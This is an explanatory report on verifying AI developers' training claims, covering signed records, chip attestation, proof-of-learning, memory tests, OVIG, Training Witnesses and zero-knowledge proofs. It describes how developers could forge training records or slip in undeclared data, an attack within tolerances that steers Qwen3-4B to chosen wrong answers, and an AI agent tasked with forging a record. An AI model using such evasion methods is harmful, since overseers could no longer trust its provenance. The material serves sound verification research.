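A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method gives a hash of 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Larkfield can therefore publish the hash of its training data as a commitment. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but if Larkfield later shows an auditor different files, the hashes won't match.

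A hash doesn't hide anything short enough to guess. If Larkfield published the hash of its chip's name, anyone could hash the names of Nvidia's products and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing it prevents this.

A digital signature shows who issued a file. Larkfield keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software calculates the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if the file has changed since it was signed, or if the signer used a different key.

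Larkfield could still sign a second version of a record and backdate it. An append-only log makes this hard. The log's software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single top hash covers everything. Anyone who saved yesterday's top hash can detect a change to an older record. In a log of a million records, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a particular record is included. If Larkfield puts the hash of its cluster logs into a public log every night during training, an auditor can detect any total that an engineer alters afterwards.

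### One record, from training job to customer

A hash of the weights alone gives no information about how Larkfield made them. To add that information, Larkfield can list the hashes of the dataset, code, settings and weights in one file and sign it. Nobody can then replace any of the four, or attach the record to a different model, without causing a mismatch.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose six kinds of training claim for such a record:

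| Training claim | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset names, versions or hashes, and the rules for sampling from them |
| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and the exact version of the code |
| Dependencies and environment | Software libraries and the hash of the packaged system they run in |
| Settings | Batch size, random seeds and the rules for adjusting the weights, in hashed form |
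| Compute context | Type of chip, driver and software tools, in hashed form |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and hashes of the output |

Developers can record and sign claims about training with two existing open-source tools. In-toto provides a standard format for statements about how a piece of software was produced. Each statement identifies the software by its hash and lists claims about it. Sigstore ties the statement's signature to an identity, such as a company account, and records the signature in a public log.

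Suppose Larkfield's training job has just finished. Its software hashes the weights, fills in the six claims and signs the statement. Before release, Larkfield adds a second set of claims about using the model safely, such as the file format, whether the download contains extra code, and the results of a malware scan. When a hospital downloads the model, the hospital's software hashes the file, checks that the hash matches the signed one and that the signature is Larkfield's, and compares the claims with the hospital's rules. It then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has reviewed it.

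If a criminal had replaced the weights on the download site, the hashes would differ and the hospital would block the file. Tan and colleagues also describe a model that arrives with no signing identity, in a format that can run code as it loads. Their system would quarantine it and list what was missing. They have published a plan for testing the system but no results yet.

The six claims do not include the number of chips, the chip-hours, the FLOP total or the cost. Larkfield could therefore sign a complete record without committing itself to "1,000 chips" or "$5 million", though the start and end times would cover its claim of 60 days. The hospital couldn't read the hashed settings unless Larkfield revealed them.

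Records can also form a chain, as in *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system from Intel Labs in which the signed record of each step includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. If Cursor had published such a chain when it released Composer 2, customers could have traced the model to Kimi K2.5 that day.

### A valid signature on a false record

A signature proves who made a statement and that it has not changed since, but not that it was true when the developer signed it. Larkfield could leave the books out of its data lineage and sign the shortened list, and every check at the hospital would pass. If Writer had signed its 2024 figures, the signature would have been valid even though the chip-hours total is probably wrong.

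A developer that signs a training record can't later deny having made it or quietly revise it. That would help a regulator or a court that already has evidence of what happened. But the developer's own software fills in the record, and an engineer can edit the software's inputs before it signs anything.

### How a chip signs for the software it runs

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the software it loads there and signs this hash, called a measurement, with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The result is an attestation, whose signature outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificate. Unless Larkfield breaks the protection, it can't run one program and get an attestation for another.

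Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used enclaves to sign training runs, but only for models with fewer than 15 million parameters on an ordinary processor. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended the idea to language models. They used an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip (GPU) with a protected mode that Nvidia calls confidential computing. A training job on their system goes as follows:

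1. The Intel processor hashes a virtual machine, a self-contained software computer that holds the training program, and starts it.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted connection. The GPU supplies a signed report on its firmware and settings, which shows that it is a genuine Nvidia chip in protected mode.
3. The training program loads the model's design, settings and tokenizer, and hashes each of them.
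4. It hashes every piece of training data as it reads it, and trains the model.
5. It hashes the finished weights and puts all the hashes into a report, along with a number from whoever requested the attestation. The number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.
6. The processor authenticates the report, and a separate Intel enclave signs it.
7. A customer or regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values they expect.

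Step 4 is harder than it sounds. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where Larkfield could swap files after the program had hashed them. The program therefore has to hash each record at the moment of use. Training also reads records in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary running hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the records' hashes together:

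dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q

Here h is a hash function, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q, a very large prime. The hashes can be multiplied in any order without changing the product. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so the product changes if someone supplies record 7 when the program requested record 3.

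In a dispute like the one over DeepSeek's hardware, the GPU's report in step 2 would also be much better evidence of which chips ran a job than an unnamed official's allegation or a company's denial. But it would cover only the jobs that DeepSeek chose to attest.

### Tests on a model that its owner won't share

Enclaves can also help when a developer and an auditor don't trust each other. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer keeps its weights secret, and the auditor keeps its test questions secret so that the developer can't train a model on the answers.

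The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs the measurement of that software together with the public half of the key. After the developer and the auditor have both checked the signature, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score. The chip then signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the enclave posts the result to a public log. Users can later request an attestation that a reply came from the model with that score.

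The same arrangement used to check a test score could also check a claim about training. A publisher could supply a program that searches for its novels, and Larkfield could load its training data. The publisher would learn only the result and the hash of the data searched. It could compare that hash with the one in the training attestation to check that Larkfield hadn't left the folder of books out of the search.

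The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues was slow because Amazon's enclaves had no GPUs. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the usual $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

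Later measurements suggest that even this was pessimistic. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that protected mode reduced the output of a busy H100 by 11.5% to 20.2%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of only 1% to 3% on newer B200 chips with well-configured software. They work for Confidential.ai and assumed the hardware was secure.

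### Speed and scale

Making the signed record adds little time to a training run. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, in about 401 minutes. Hashing and signing added about three seconds when the data fitted in protected memory, and 24 minutes when the program had to hash each record from disk.

The same hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record of 1,024 tokens. Hashing Larkfield's 2 trillion tokens would therefore take one processor core about 55 days. Divided among 125 servers with eight chips each, the work would take about 11 hours per server during a 60-day run. Preparing the data takes less time than training on it, so hashing lengthens preparation by a larger proportion. It increased the time for one preparation job from 236 seconds to 379. A developer that wanted to prove it had filtered out instructions for making pathogens would have to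 accept this longer preparation time.

These figures leave out the overhead of protected mode itself, which depends mainly on how much the chips communicate. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average as training without protection, and almost 42 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. The GPUs exchanged many small messages and had to encrypt and check each one. Combining the messages into larger ones cut the slowdown for that model to about threefold.

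Asad and Grunseid got much better results with eight B200s in one server. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, and they attribute all the extra time to encrypted traffic between chips.

| Test | Largest training setup | Added time | Signed record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | One server without GPUs, under 15 million parameters | Up to 0.32%, on top of protected mode | Yes |
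| Spoczynski and colleagues | Intel processors, fine-tuning small models such as BERT | Under 8% | Yes |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | One H100, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model | About 6% or less for training and 2% or less for fine-tuning, on top of protected mode | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs | 8.7 times as long on average | No |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 11% to 13%, or 24% in 8-bit format | No |

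The largest of these tests used eight GPUs, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048, or 256 eight-GPU servers. The main obstacle to reaching that scale is the network between servers. GPUs normally send data straight to the network card, but protected mode blocks this on current hardware, so the data has to pass through the processors of both servers. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU on the encrypted path between processor and GPU.

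At that speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about 56 days, roughly the length of the entire training run, to send V3's 10^20 bytes of traffic between experts once. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek arranged the experts to reduce this traffic. An emerging standard would let the GPU and network card exchange data directly inside the protected area, but Asad and Grunseid could not yet test it.

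Protected mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to time work on the GPU, because precise timings could leak secrets. Without these tools, a team would find it harder to speed up a large training run.

Some researchers avoid these problems by training on unprotected GPUs and using an enclave to check the calculations. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), ordinary GPUs do the fine-tuning at full speed and record commitments as they go, and an enclave on a standard processor checks parts of the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) likewise has an enclave repeat a random sample of the GPU's calculations.

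### Trusting the manufacturer, the building and the data

With hardware attestation, outsiders have to trust Intel and Nvidia instead of taking Larkfield's word for what it ran. The manufacturer designs the chip and certifies its keys, so a design flaw or a dishonest employee could undermine every attestation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to trust. But then breaking any one manufacturer's enclave is enough to leak the weights. The repetition is affordable for a benchmark but would double the cost of a whole training run.

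Physical access is a more serious problem for training claims than for most uses of this technology. Cloud companies use the technology to protect customers' data from the owner of the computers, but an AI developer may own the computers and have a reason to lie. Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly broken such protections, and Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, including tapping the memory connections and swapping the GPU.

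Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could attest to a training run that never happened. A regulator relying on attestation would therefore want the chips to be sealed and subject to surprise inspections, or housed by a rental company with no stake in the developer's claim. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary" and proposes repeating parts of the training instead, which needs no trusted chip.

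A program's measurement is useful only if someone has read the program. Larkfield's code could fetch the books over the network and skip the hashing, and the chip would still sign the code's measurement correctly. For their audits, Schnabl and colleagues want the enclave's software and build instructions to be public, so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare the hash. A developer that considers its training code a trade secret would have to show it to a reviewer instead.

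Attestation does not rule out unintentional bugs in the training code. Duddu and colleagues point out that it guarantees that a computation took place, not that it was correct. For example, Anthropic's scoring code accidentally received its models' reasoning, and an attestation of that training would have been valid despite the bug.

The dataset's hash has a similar limit, because it identifies the files that the program read but not where they came from. If Larkfield's folder of "public web text" contains pirated novels, the attestation will still be valid. Anyone can calculate a public dataset's hash and compare it with the attested one, but somebody has to examine a private dataset and vouch for it, which is why Duddu and colleagues combine the chip's signature with certificates from outside organisations. A reviewer could trace Larkfield's files to contracts and crawler logs and sign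 the files' hash. The chip's attestation would then show that the training program had used those files to produce the weights.

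## Proofs of training checked by repeating steps

A reviewer who doubts Larkfield's signed records could repeat the whole training run and compare the weights. That would take another 1.44 million chip-hours, or about $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour. But training consists of many small steps, one for each batch of data, and repeating a few of them costs much less. If Larkfield saved the weights before and after a step and hands them over with the batch, the reviewer can redo the step and check whether the result matches the saved weights.

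Suppose Larkfield used 4 million tokens in each step, so its 2 trillion tokens took 500,000 steps. Repeating 1% of those steps would cost about $29,000. If all the repeated steps match, the reviewer has evidence for the declared data and the token count, and therefore for the training compute. The check does not cover what Larkfield paid or any training runs it never mentioned.

### Proof-of-Learning

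Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over stolen models, in which the real owner could show how it had trained the weights and a thief could not. The trainer does the following:

1. It draws random starting weights and records the method it used.
2. At every step, it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
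3. It saves a checkpoint every k steps.
4. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.

The verifier later checks the record:

1. It tests whether the starting weights look like random draws of the declared kind.
2. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, for example by squaring the change in every weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
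3. For each pass through the data, it picks the few largest jumps.
4. It loads the checkpoint before each of these jumps, checks the data against the hashes, and repeats the k steps.
5. It accepts the interval if

distance(repeated weights, saved weights) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets beforehand.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the intervals with the largest weight changes because honest training usually changes the weights a little at a time, while a false record probably has to include a large change somewhere. However, the trainer can work out in advance which intervals the verifier will pick.

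The test of the starting weights prevents a trainer from passing off partly trained weights as random ones. In experiments with two image models, it detected training after an average of seven steps for the smaller model and one step for the larger. A trainer that starts from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too. A full proof for Composer 2 would therefore have required a proof for Kimi K2.5 that only Moonshot could have made.

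Longer intervals between checkpoints save storage but require more computation for each check. If Larkfield's model has 100 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, one checkpoint takes 200 gigabytes. Saving one after every step would take 100 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take 100 terabytes, but the verifier would have to repeat 1,000 steps, or 2,880 chip-hours, to test a single interval.

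The verifier also has to see the data for the steps it repeats. Jia and colleagues trained their image models on the same examples 200 times. A verifier that repeated a random 1% of the steps in each pass would see about 87% of the examples. Language models usually train on most documents about once, so Larkfield would reveal only about 1% of its data at the same rate of checking.

### Why honest repeats don't match exactly

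Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the first two numbers and then the third gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which this format cannot hold, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

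A graphics chip adds up thousands of products for each number it outputs, and different chips group the additions differently, which can change the result. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia chips. The A100 returned the correct answer, 0.0020, and the L40S returned 0. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, fixed the random seed and the software version and turned on the software's deterministic settings, but three types of Nvidia chip still produced three different models.

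The differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them for one small image model, as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. The difference was about 0.1% when they repeated single steps from saved checkpoints, and about 96% when they repeated the entire run of 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and data order. Comparing only the final weights would therefore not distinguish an honest repeat from a model trained independently.

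Short intervals avoid most of this drift, but the verifier still needs a tolerance larger than the differences that arise in honest training. Any difference caused by cheating will also pass if it is smaller than the tolerance. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Later researchers produced false proofs that passed the check. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the errors that the tolerance has to allow.

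### The chance that false steps escape

The odds work much as they do when an auditor samples files from a data manifest. If the verifier repeats each step with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of k false steps escape is

(1 − p)^k

If the verifier has a probability p of 1% of catching each false step, it misses a single false step 99% of the time, all of 50 false steps 61% of the time, and all of 300 about 5% of the time. In general, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching a developer who makes 3/p false steps.

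For Larkfield, 300 steps contain 1.2 billion tokens, or about 9,000 novels. It would probably be caught if it trained on that many undeclared novels in steps of their own, but probably not if it trained on only 1,500. Mixing the same 1,500 novels evenly into the whole run would be much riskier, because all 500,000 steps would then be false.

The formula depends on three conditions. The trainer must fix its record before it learns which steps the verifier will repeat, since otherwise it could falsify only steps that won't be checked. It must not be able to start again if the verifier happens to pick a false step. And repeating a false step must always expose it. If a repeat exposes a false step only one time in ten, because the difference between the recorded and repeated results is usually within the tolerance, then a trainer with 300 false steps will avoid detection 74% of the time instead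 of 5%.

Checkpoint spacing also affects the chance of catching false steps. If the verifier can only repeat whole intervals between checkpoints, k is the number of false intervals rather than false steps. Larkfield could fit 300 false steps in a row into one 1,000-step interval, and a verifier who checked 1% of the intervals would miss them 99% of the time.

### Fresh memory of the training data

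Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that took little enough computation to run on every interval. They had governments in mind as verifiers, and pointed out that a government repeating every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. They also set a harder standard than Jia and colleagues, requiring the check to work even against a developer willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

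Their test relies on the model's short-term memory. A model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a piece of training text d and a checkpoint W, they measure

memory(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where a lower loss means better predictions. If Larkfield says it used certain documents between checkpoints 7 and 8, the memory score for those documents should jump at checkpoint 8. A checkpoint that Larkfield had invented, or had made from different data, would not show the jump.

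A developer might still look for a second dataset that could explain the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the training data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the checkpoints would no longer match the declared order.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of the Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. The jump in memorization was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. Scoring 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

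The test is good at detecting data that the developer claims to have used but did not. It could distinguish intervals with small omissions from complete ones, so it could expose a company that exaggerated its token count. Undeclared data is much harder to detect, because the verifier can't test a model's memory of documents that the verifier doesn't know about. Adding 5% computer code to one interval of GPT-2's training left the memory scores unchanged, but it made the weights move unusually far in that interval, and repeating the interval exposed the difference. A modest addition to a few intervals would escape both checks, and Choi and colleagues say their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

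The method also requires the verifier to see the training data, code and weights, and to have hardware that can repeat the suspicious intervals. Because the data order is fixed, the method can't be used for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training examples during training. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristics and do not claim to have proved that the tests work against every forgery.

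### Making the numbers match

Srivastava and colleagues instead tried to remove the need for a tolerance. In their scheme, a client pays a company to train a model, and an auditor repeats the whole run if the client becomes suspicious. Both the company and the auditor hash their checkpoints during training. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. For 500,000 checkpoints, 19 comparisons are enough to find the first step where they disagree. A judge can then repeat that one step to see who is right.

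This works only if honest runs match exactly, since even the smallest rounding difference produces a different hash. The trainer therefore calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds the result after each layer. Rounding removes most of the differences between chips but fails when a value lies near the halfway point. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way in these borderline cases.

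The weights were identical across three types of Nvidia chip, both for a 23-million-parameter image model and for a fine-tuned 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The main obstacle is storage, because the trainer can't tell in advance which few values the auditor will need. The trainer logged about 18 megabytes for each GPT-2 step of 512 tokens. At that rate, training on 2 trillion tokens would require about 70 petabytes of storage, even for a model as small as GPT-2. The method also calculates with extra digits, while current practice is to use fewer. Developers such as DeepSeek use 8-bit arithmetic for speed. Srivastava and colleagues left the problem of checking training spread across many chips to future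 work.

Badash and colleagues leave the original training unchanged and make the auditor's computer imitate the trainer's chip. They ran chosen numbers through Nvidia chips to find the order in which the chips add, how many digits they keep and when they round. They then wrote a program that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It matched every result in their tests, including multiplications of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, for three generations of Nvidia chip and three number formats.

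Exact matching would let an auditor set the tolerance for these operations to zero. But Badash and colleagues reproduced individual matrix multiplications, not a full training run, and an ordinary processor is much slower than the chips it imitates. The auditor also has to know which chip the trainer used. The differences between chips could be useful in a dispute like the one over DeepSeek's hardware, because a result that matches one chip's rounding but not another's would be a clue to which kind produced it. This wouldn't be proof, since the developer could use the same program to imitate another chip.

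### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, Liu and Sharma move most of the checking to the developer's own machines and do it while training is under way. They want to help researchers check one another's results, since few can afford to repeat someone else's pre-training run. Their software runs beside the training program and creates a record as follows:

1. Before a step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state (numbers that the training program carries over from earlier steps) and hashes of the batch.
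2. The training program performs the step.
3. The software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
4. It calculates a random number from these records and a secret. In the main tests, this selects 1% of steps for replay.
5. For a selected step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared training code on the same batch, and compares the results.
6. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then replaces the signing key so that nobody can use the old key to rewrite the record.

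The trainer cannot know whether the software will replay a step until the step's result has been recorded. The software replays selected steps immediately on the same chips, which largely avoids the rounding differences between chip types. A verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a trainer can't keep restarting until none of its false steps is selected for replay.

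The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, has to be cheap enough to calculate at every step. For each weight matrix W, the software calculates

sketch = W × Q

where Q is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than W. Each number in the sketch is a weighted sum of one row of W. Someone could change the weights so that all the sums stay the same, but not by changing only a few weights. With ten sums per row, for example, a change that leaves them all intact has to alter at least 11 weights in that row. Anyone who later receives the finished model can calculate its sketch and check that it matches the record.

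A trainer could also hide undeclared books in the training code instead of the data, and replaying the steps would not reveal them because every replay would reproduce the same result. To detect this, Liu and Sharma's software compiles the code for a training step into a sealed program and measures its size, since a program big enough to contain many books would stand out.

#### Asking whether a text was used

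The record contains a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch, where L is a fixed length. To check whether Larkfield trained on a novel, a publisher could hash the novel in the same way and search for matches. A match would show that the matching text was in the training data. Finding no matches would show that the novel's wording was not in any declared batch, and the random replays make it risky for Larkfield to use undeclared batches.

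A verifier cannot get that second answer by testing a finished model. With only the final weights and the record, a verifier can confirm that particular texts, such as benchmark questions, were left out. To confirm the full list of training data, the verifier also needs the developer to disclose the data. The search covers only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase or summary of the novel.

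#### How well it worked

Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. They added, removed and swapped training text, and the system caught nearly every run in which the change was large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and the system caught added data that the memory test of Choi and colleagues missed. However, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through training, which makes it easiest for a random check to find. Under the formula above, data concentrated in a few steps would usually go undetected.

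Training a 2-billion-parameter model split between two H100 chips took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. Those measurements covered 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a commercial developer would use.

Liu and Sharma also prove a limit on how often false steps can go undetected, but in the worst case it is much weaker than their experimental results. If a false step leaves both the sketch and the optimiser state unchanged, the replay can catch it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 100 sums per row, a false step that altered only 101 weights might have about a one-in-two-billion chance of being caught. Training on undeclared text changes far more weights, so this weakness matters more for deliberate edits to the weights than for undeclared books.

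#### What a verifier has to trust

The program that signs the records and decides which steps to replay runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma call it the attestor and protect it by obfuscation, which scrambles its code to make it very hard to read or alter. They assume that the trainer cannot copy the code, change it or imitate what it does. Anyone who extracted its secrets could sign a false record. Their formal guarantees assume a stronger link based on cryptographic proofs, but they used obfuscation instead because it is faster.

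As a small test, Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and told it to produce a false record that would pass. The agent failed after eight hours. They say this was not a full security audit and don't claim the protection is complete. A developer with a lot of money at stake could use better tools and spend months on the problem. For a research leaderboard, where cheats gain less, obfuscation may be enough.

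The verifier also needs the starting weights, and the system does not examine how they were made. A record for Composer 2 could have covered Cursor's own training, but not Moonshot's earlier training.

### OVIG

OVIG, a system that Su and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune an open model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training settings. The company trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes a hash that commits it to all of them. A random draw then selects some intervals, and a committee checks the company's work by repeating the training for those intervals on its own hardware.

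Because the committee may use different chips, OVIG needs a tolerance, which it applies to gradients instead of weights. A gradient lists how much, and in which direction, changing each weight would affect the loss. Using the same batch, the committee calculates one gradient from the weights it got by repeating the training steps and another from the company's saved weights, then compares the two gradients weight by weight.

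Su and colleagues avoided the single distance that Jia and colleagues used for two reasons. Training programs often shrink or cap a gradient before applying it, which can make a deviation harder to see in the weights. A single distance can also hide a large change to a few weights among millions of tiny changes. OVIG therefore sorts the differences and checks them at many points, from the smallest 1% to the largest, with separate limits for absolute differences and for differences relative to the size of the gradient.

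To set the limits, Su and colleagues repeated honest training on ten types of graphics chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. In later honest training, at most 0.433% of steps exceeded a limit. For the audits, they tripled the limits. A limit set using one dataset still rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from another. The company loses its payment if even one interval is rejected, so if the committee checked 25 intervals with such a limit, it would wrongly reject an honest company about 24% of the time.

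#### Tests against cheating

Su and colleagues first tested four shortcuts: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with fewer digits than declared, and altering the input data. OVIG detected every case in the intervals it checked. The average differences ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit.

They then simulated a cheat who knows the limits and, while staying within them, pushes the model as hard as possible towards chosen wrong answers. With no check in place, this changed the answer in 86% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In a similar experiment on an image model, overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the manipulation.

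| Check that the cheat had to pass | Successful attacks on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memory test of Choi and colleagues | 86% |
| Distance test of Jia and colleagues, every step | 0% |
| Distance test of Jia and colleagues, every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| OVIG, every step or every 2,000 steps | 0% |

The distance test gets worse as the intervals get longer because differences accumulate even in honest training, and the tolerance has to grow to allow for them. OVIG's developers produced these results using simplified versions of the other methods that they rebuilt themselves. The results are therefore better evidence that the distance test weakens than of the methods' exact ranking. The memory test's failure is less surprising because Choi and colleagues had already said it could not detect small additions.

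#### Cost, deposits and limits

For a fine-tuning run of 1 million steps, Su and colleagues estimate that checking 5% of the intervals with a committee of five would add 14.3% to the computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps would reduce storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

At that rate, the committee would check 25 of 500 intervals, and a company that cheated in only one would escape detection 95% of the time. To deter this, OVIG makes the company pay a deposit, which it loses if the committee rejects an interval. Su and colleagues calculate that about $493 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable in their example. Under their formula, the deposit rises with the potential gain from cheating, so a company that would gain $1 million by hiding a deviation would have to deposit about $21 million.

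OVIG can catch only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it does not examine attacks on the optimiser state. It also requires most of the committee to be honest and the company to act in its financial interest. The committee needs the customer's data to repeat the training, and OVIG does nothing to keep that data private. That would rule it out for a developer that treats its data as a trade secret.

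### The methods side by side

| Method | Who does the checking | What the developer reveals | What it catches | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning (Jia and colleagues) | Verifier repeats selected intervals | Checkpoints, settings, data for those intervals | Differences larger than the tolerance | Image model, about 23 million parameters |
| Memory test (Choi and colleagues) | Verifier scores samples and repeats suspicious intervals | All data, code and checkpoints | Missing data and large additions | 1 billion parameters |
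| Logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Auditor repeats the whole run | Data, settings, hashes and rounding logs | Any difference in the saved weights | 117 million parameters |
| Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) | Auditor, on an ordinary processor | Inputs to the repeated calculation, type of chip | Any difference in a matrix multiplication | Single multiplications, 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Software on the developer's machines; verifier reads the record | Starting and final weights, hashes of data | False steps, if there are enough of them | 2 billion parameters, two chips |
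| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Committee repeats random intervals | Data, settings, checkpoints for those intervals | Deviations visible in the gradients | 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 million trained in the attack tests |

All of these models are tiny compared with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. To repeat even one step at that size, a verifier would need about 100 chips like DeepSeek's just to hold the weights and optimiser state in memory, since these take up roughly 12 bytes per parameter, or 8 terabytes in total. A university or a small regulator might be able to pay for the few hours of computation but still not have a cluster that large.

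Choi and colleagues suggest a way around this. The verifier could ask the developer to repeat a chosen interval on the developer's own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter intervals and ask again, until the remaining piece is small enough to check independently. Nobody has tested this on a large model, and the verifier would still need enough memory to load the final piece.

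## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Anyone who repeats Larkfield's training steps needs its data, its checkpoints and enough chips to run the model. A zero-knowledge proof would remove all three requirements. Larkfield would publish a commitment to its dataset, another to its finished weights, and a proof that a stated training procedure produced the weights from the data. A regulator could check the proof without seeing the data or the weights.

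But Larkfield would have to reveal the procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the checking program effectively contains the training algorithm, which is often a trade secret. The regulator would also need to know the model's design and the number of training steps, and could calculate the training compute from these. A proof could therefore settle a dispute over a FLOP total, but a company like Google, which withholds such totals to protect its approach, might not want to provide a proof.

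### From a training update to a proof

Larkfield first commits to its data and starting weights. A plain hash would fix them, but most of these systems use commitments that also let the developer prove facts about the hidden data and weights later. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit. After the commitment, a public source of random numbers sets the order of the data, so the developer can't pick an order that steers the model.

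Next, Larkfield has to express a training update as equations. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies every fraction by a fixed factor, such as 65,536, and rounds it. Addition and multiplication carry over directly, but division needs a trick. To show that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit requires

2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

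17 divided by 5 rounds to 3, and 39 = 30 + 9, so r is 9. A developer who claimed 4 would need r to be −1, which the rule forbids.

Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to short equations, so the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of 65,536 entries. Its inputs are too large for one table, so it splits each input into five parts, looks up the exponential of each part, and multiplies the results.

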